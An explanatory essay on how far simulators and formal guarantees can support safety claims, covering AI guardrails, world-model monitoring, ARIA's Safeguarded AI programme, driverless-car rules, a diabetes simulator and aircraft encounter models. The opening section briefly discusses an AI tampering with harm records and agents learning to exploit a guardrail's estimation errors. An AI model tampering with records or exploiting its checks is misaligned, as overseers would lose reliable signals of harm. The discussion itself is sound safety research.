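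Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. As data accumulate, the true theory's weight approaches 1, and eventually the theory with the largest product of weight and harm predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an AI's actions usually change what it observes next, which violates the theorem's assumption.

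One test of the guardrails used an artificial task in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action gives a random reward, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories about the rewards, one of which is true. For the theorem to apply at 95% confidence, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00005.

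With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple weighted average. The guarantee therefore seems to require giving up a great deal of usefulness, even in a small problem where the true theory is certain to be on the list.

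Risk also accumulates over an episode, even when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. Over 25 such actions, the chance of an explosion can reach 93%. To keep that chance below 1%, the guardrail would have to reject any action with a risk above about 0.04%.

The limit again depends on the realizability assumption. If the true theory is not on the list, $w_0$ is zero and the limit disappears. With independent data, the weight then moves to the theories closest to the truth, as it does when engineers calibrate a wrong simulator. As a result, even the most cautious theory that keeps much weight can imply that a dangerous action is safe.

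Bengio and colleagues discuss a subtler problem with how the system learns about harm. The harm signal could mean that harm has occurred, or only that someone has recorded it. The data cannot distinguish these two theories until the recording fails, and then the evidence favors the wrong one. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories under consideration. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

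For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and its errors would weaken the limit. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit these errors the way trained policies exploit bugs in a simulator.

### Monitoring the world model during use

A proof about a model holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate, and conditions can change after the proof is complete. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model continuously while the system runs. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and its environment, not between an AI and human values.

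At each step the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor observes which state actually occurs and scores the prediction. One standard score, the Brier score, is

$$\sum_{x'} \left(\hat y(x') - \mathbb{1}\{x'=x\}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat y(x')$ is the predicted probability of state $x'$, $x$ is the state that occurred, and the indicator is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. The score runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong state. The monitor keeps a running average and puts a margin of error around it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, this interval contains the true expected average at every step, however long the system runs. The proof does not require the environment to stay the same.

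A score can be hard to interpret on its own. A model that gives heads a probability of 50% scores exactly 0.5 on every toss, whether the coin is fair or always lands heads. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare the model with a reference model. If the coin always lands heads, a reference model that gives heads a probability of 90% scores 0.02 per toss, and the comparison quickly shows that the 50% model is worse. In their tests on standard benchmark models, the comparison could often identify the better model after a few hundred observations. The basic monitor took about 0.26 milliseconds per step, even with a million possible next states.

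Henzinger and colleagues write that, without assumptions about the environment, "little can be said" about how well the model matches it overall. The monitor's interval describes only the match so far, so a model that has predicted perfectly for a year could still be wrong tomorrow. An average over a long history is also slow to reveal a change. If the model gets worse after 100,000 good steps and its score per step rises by 0.5, the average rises by only about 0.005 over the next 1,000 steps.

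Rare disasters are even harder to catch. Suppose a model gives falls a probability of zero, but the real robot falls once every 1,000 steps. By the paper's formula, at 95% confidence, the robot would have to fall about 36 times before the monitor's interval ruled out a perfect model. A human observer would reject the model after the first fall. Henzinger and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to important errors, such as leaving a state that the model considers permanently safe, but it too can react only after the error occurs. Monitoring works best when harmless errors come first, such as a robot braking slightly worse than predicted for several minutes, because the fallback controller then has time to act.

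### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been running a £59 million programme on these ideas since 2024. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The agency hoped this would build agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

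ARIA has since changed the programme's direction twice. It first cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools that help AI agents write models and proofs. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus.

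Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the original plan assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that events have disproved this. The agency is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code used on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools, as they mature, to power grids, transport and medical devices.

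Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are already mathematical and the world model can be much smaller. Ammann cites an earlier American defense program in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the model can still leave something out, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

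## What regulators require before they rely on simulation

Regulators usually decide whether to trust a simulator without a proof or a known limit on its error. They ask how its makers built it, how they compared it with real data and what they will use it for, and they normally want some real tests too. The newest rules cover self-driving cars. Medicine and aviation have relied on simulators for longer, and regulators and engineers there have had to deal with simulators that turned out to be incomplete or out of date.

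### The UN rules for automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. R185 takes effect in January 2027, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. GTR 26 has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to notify the UN if it cannot.

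Under new global rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers present the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

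The safety case must also show how completely the tests cover the situations the car will meet. According to paragraphs of the rules quoted by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their coverage claims, and assessors check whether simulation, track and road tests together provide sufficient coverage. Foretellix concludes that under the rules "miles driven is not evidence", but that phrase does not appear in any of the paragraphs it quotes.

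Combining track, road and simulation tests is sensible, but it can hide a weakness in the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer tests a car on a dry track and dry roads, and covers heavy rain only in simulation. The combined coverage looks complete, but all the real data that could confirm the simulator's accuracy come from dry conditions, so the evidence about rain depends on a simulator that nobody has checked in rain. An assessor would have to ask which conditions the simulator's validation data came from, as well as which situations the tests covered.

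A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN's GTR 26 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). In an earlier proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained that assessors may run their own confirmatory tests in simulation but should keep them within the toolchain's capabilities.

The rules leave a lot to judgment. At a UN meeting in March 2026, the co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on manufacturers' safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American carmakers' group, supported combining simulation, track and road tests. But it objected that the draft's requirements for simulators were "extremely prescriptive",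 because some cover the qualifications of individual staff, and that they gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

The second complaint, about the missing benchmark, seems stronger than the first. It is reasonable to check staff training, because people who don't understand a simulator's limits can easily misuse it. But without a benchmark, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same simulator. The UN has not settled the matter for other vehicle rules either. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues at a workshop on letting simulation replace physical tests.

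### How the EU checks a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed requirements for simulators. It covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. A manufacturer may use simulation to support its application, but not as the only evidence. The authority must also run or watch a minimum set of real tests. These include a dummy pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead braking hard.

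These real tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they were sampled randomly from real driving, passing 50 of them would show only that the car fails less than about 6% of the time. Any claim about rarer failures therefore depends mostly on the simulator and on the manufacturer's own testing.

To show that the simulator is credible, the manufacturer has to:

1. describe its purpose, assumptions and known limitations
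2. check the code for mistakes and estimate the numerical errors
3. vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most
4. compare its output with real measurements, such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the car starts to brake
5. estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and work out how much it affects the results

If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add a safety margin. Suppose a simulated car braking from 50 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 stops in 12.3 m. If the real coefficient could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the stopping distance could be as long as 14.0 m. The simulated car would then have to stop at least 1.8 m before a pedestrian to count as safe.

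This margin covers only errors the manufacturer has thought of. For errors in the model's structure, the regulation suggests comparing different modeling approaches where possible, but this comparison cannot reveal an effect that all the models leave out.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and must justify it for the purpose of the test. Some flexibility makes sense, since ranking systems against each other requires less accuracy than estimating a crash rate, but it also lets the company seeking approval propose the standard for its own simulator. The authority can examine the documents and run physical tests to check the simulator, so the value of its oversight depends heavily on how often it does.

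The assessment defines an "envelope" in which the manufacturer may use the simulator, which directly limits claims to validated conditions. This limit is hard to reconcile with another clause, which requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator will "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". That is plausible at 40 km/h if the simulator has matched reality at 30 and 50. It is much less plausible beyond the tested range, where the engineer in the drag example went wrong.

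Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes a specification, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, meant to make such assessments more consistent. The specification qualifies a simulator on its performance, development and use. Manufacturers can submit the result as part of their evidence under R185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements. Use matters because even an accurate simulator gives misleading results when applied to conditions it cannot represent.

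### Billions of simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on checking software automatically, thinks the industry still has no scientific way to prove that a robotaxi is safe. In an October 2026 Chinese-language interview, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he called an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident technically meaningless. He said simulated miles are meaningful only if the company links them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configurations it tested.

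Ten billion simulated miles without an accident would show, at 95% confidence, that a car's accident rate in simulation is below one per 3.3 billion miles. But if the simulator omits a danger that comes up once in a million real miles, the real rate could be more than 3,000 times that limit.

Sifakis sees the deeper problem as the lack of a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests include every dangerous situation. Engineers have such criteria for traditional software, but not for self-driving cars. He estimates that driving involves about 15 maneuvers. Engineers can test each one separately, but they also have to test combinations, which is harder. Fifteen maneuvers give 225 sequences of two and 3,375 of three, even before accounting for variations in weather or traffic.

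R185 partly answers this objection, because manufacturers now have to define and justify their coverage. But "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions is a weaker standard than coverage of every dangerous situation, and it leaves out conditions that nobody anticipated.

Even perfect coverage would not show how often the car fails. If a tester runs each of the 3,375 sequences once, a car that fails 1% of the time in one sequence and never in the others will pass every test 99% of the time. To support a failure rate below 1% in each sequence, the tester would need 299 runs of each without a failure, or about a million runs in total.

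The same arithmetic is the best argument for simulation, because a million runs are easy in a simulator but impractical on a test track. Siemens, which sells simulation software, says that safety-relevant events are very rare in real-world tests, and accepts that simulation can contribute to a safety argument only if it is credible. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology that contributed to the ISO specification, told Highways News that simulation is "at the core of any credible safety case". Both companies have an interest in regulators accepting simulation. Sifakis also has commercial ties, as chief scientific adviser to the AI center of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

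Sifakis and the industry both accept validated simulation. Caocao, for example, plans to check simulated results against tests with real vehicles. The two sides disagree about whether current validation methods are good enough to support a claim that a car is safe.

### Waymo's record on real roads

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, now has enough real driving data to draw some conclusions about safety without a simulator. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

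These miles come from the real-world distribution, so they avoid the sim-to-real gap, but they cover only the places, conditions and software versions in which the cars drove. An average can also hide poor performance in a less common setting. Suppose freeways accounted for 5% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets and just as many on freeways, the overall reduction would still be 82%.

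On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets.

None of the incidents led to an injury crash, so a record of such crashes would not have revealed this problem. The incidents count as failures only under a broader criterion that includes disobeying a road closure. The EU regulation requires real tests with road works, access restrictions and officers directing traffic, where these are part of the car's operating conditions. But it doesn't apply in California, and a car might pass a few such tests and still fail in an unusual closure.

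To judge the quality of Waymo's simulations, someone would have to compare their predictions with what later happened. Neither the good record nor the suspension is evidence about that quality. A company with a poor simulator could still have safe cars because it tests carefully on real roads, and a company with an excellent simulator could still have a fault in a situation it never simulated.

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to make roughly this kind of comparison. Every year they must show that their vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before approval. They must also report newly discovered scenarios that matter for safety, and report serious crashes without delay. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticizes this approach for not resolving the risks during approval, which in his view makes the public subjects of an experiment that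 continues after the vehicles go on sale.

That is a fair description, but there is no obvious alternative, because establishing a very low failure rate takes so many real miles. Regulators can still limit how many people are exposed while the evidence accumulates. The EU has allowed up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. If 1,500 vehicles each drove eight hours a day, they would log about 4.4 million hours in a year, enough to expect about four cases of a failure that happens once in a million hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward allowing unlimited numbers, starting with automated valet parking, where vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h.

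### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar with a sensor and automatically controls an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test the control software on animals before people. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

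*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of equations for how the body absorbs sugar from a meal and responds to insulin, with its own parameter values. The developers drew these values from a distribution meant to span the variation among real patients. The simulator also reproduces the errors of particular glucose sensors and the way particular pumps deliver insulin.

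The simulator's developers adapted a model based on detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes, so they had to check that the virtual patients behaved like real ones. They compared how strongly insulin lowered blood sugar in the virtual and real populations. They also checked whether the simulator could reproduce blood sugar traces from children in clinical studies and from adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered.

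An algorithm that keeps all 300 virtual patients safe has, by the usual formula, a failure rate below 1% in the virtual population. For the 100 virtual children alone, the limit is about 3%. Neither limit carries over to real patients by itself. Kovatchev and colleagues presented simulation as a way to rule out bad algorithms and test extreme situations before clinical trials, which still had to follow.

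The accepted 2008 version of the simulator lacked two effects that matter most when blood sugar is dangerously low. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014), by Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, describes a revision that added both. New studies had shown that insulin's effect grows disproportionately once blood sugar falls below a certain level, and the revised simulator accounts for this. It also includes glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar.

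Visentin and colleagues (2014) then compared the new version with a trial in which 24 patients ate dinner and breakfast, once with ordinary insulin treatment and once with automatic control. They reported that the simulator matched the patients' traces. Including automatic control was important because a simulator that is accurate under one way of giving insulin can be wrong under another.

*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin et al., 2018) describes another revision, which added the changes in a patient's sensitivity to insulin over the day. A developer who used earlier versions to simulate several days was relying on them outside the conditions for which they were designed.

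The FDA's decision was easier to justify than a decision to approve a car. The simulator only had to be a better guide than animals, whose metabolism also differs from people's, and passing the simulated test led to a supervised trial with a few patients. An error in the simulator would still matter, but it was much less likely to go unnoticed because doctors could measure the patients' blood sugar and intervene.

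### Turning recorded air traffic into a distribution

Airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Real near-collisions are too rare and dangerous to serve as tests, so engineers estimate the benefit of TCAS in simulation. For this they need a realistic distribution of encounters, which are situations where two aircraft come close enough that the system might have to act.

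*Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk* (Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built such distributions from radar recordings across the United States. They distinguished two types of encounter. If air traffic control is managing at least one of the aircraft, a controller will often have intervened before they get close, so their movements are related and the researchers had to learn from recorded pairs. If neither aircraft is under such control, they usually come together by chance, so the researchers could learn how single aircraft fly and then pair them at random.

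The researchers extracted features such as altitude, speed, turn rate and rate of climb from each recording. Ten features with six possible values each would give about 60 million combinations, and no dataset is large enough to count how often each one occurs. They therefore used a Bayesian network, in which each feature depends directly on only a few others. If each depends on at most two, the network needs no more than about 1,800 probabilities. A similar network describes how the aircraft's movements change from moment to moment.

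The network then generates new encounters with roughly the same statistics as the recorded ones. Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system, and compare how often the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{near collision with the system})}{\Pr(\text{near collision without it})}$$

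A ratio of 0.1 means that the system reduces near collisions by 90%, after counting any that it causes, for example by telling a pilot to climb into the other aircraft's path.

Starting each simulation at an encounter makes rare events much easier to study. Suppose an encounter happens once in 1,000 flight hours, and 0.2% of encounters end in a near collision. Engineers would have to simulate about 500,000 ordinary flight hours to see one near collision, but only about 500 encounters. They can use the recordings to estimate separately how often encounters happen. Simulations of self-driving cars have no equally clear starting point, because almost any moment in traffic can turn dangerous.

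The risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters as well as on the system. Suppose the system leaves 5% of the risk in one type of encounter and 40% in another. If the second type accounts for a tenth of the near collisions that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 0.085. If traffic changes and the second type's share rises to half, the same system has a ratio of 0.225.

Air traffic changed after the models originally used to certify TCAS were built. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that these models did not reflect the current mix of aircraft or newer procedures, and left out aircraft without transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's position. Leaving out those aircraft matters for drones, which may meet them. The laboratory built new models from newer recordings, and published second versions of its two main models in 2013 and 2018.

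Radar records how aircraft fly, but the simulation also needs a model of how pilots respond to the system's instructions, and pilots do not always respond as designers expect. The *ACAS Guide* from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, gives an example. The spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but monitoring of real flights found that some did the opposite. A later version of TCAS replaced it with "Level off, level off".

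### Different checks for different claims

| Simulator or rules | What people check beforehand | What they leave to real use | Limit on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185 and GTR 26 | Safety case, coverage and credibility of the test environments | Continuous monitoring and reporting | Foreseeable conditions in the car's intended area of operation |
| EU 2022/1426 | The simulator's code, match with real data and uncertainty, plus real tests | Immediate reports of serious crashes and yearly reports | An envelope of permitted use for each simulator |
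| Diabetes simulator | Whether virtual patients respond like real ones | Effects on real patients, first in supervised trials | Replaces animal trials only |
| Aircraft encounter models | Whether simulated encounters reflect recorded traffic | Pilots' responses and changes in traffic | The aircraft and airspace in the recordings |

The encounter models come closest to supporting a guarantee about failure rates, because aviation researchers estimated the simulated distribution from a large sample of the real one. The rules for cars concentrate on whether the simulator computes each situation correctly and whether the tests include enough situations. Both are necessary, but neither determines how often each situation occurs. A manufacturer that wants to claim a crash rate has to get those frequencies from recorded driving, as the aviation researchers got theirs from radar.

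The diabetes simulator supports the narrowest claim and probably has the safest role. Regulators could treat a self-driving car's simulated results similarly, as a reason to allow a small supervised trial but not unlimited sales. The EU did something like this by limiting registrations, although driverless vehicles there carry members of the public from the start.

Both older simulators were missing something important when people first relied on them. Their makers found out because they kept collecting real data and comparing it with the simulator. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report on their cars' performance and keep the simulator's documentation up to date. A yearly comparison of the simulator's predictions with events on the road would go further, because a car can perform well for years while its simulator remains wrong about a situation the car has not yet encountered.
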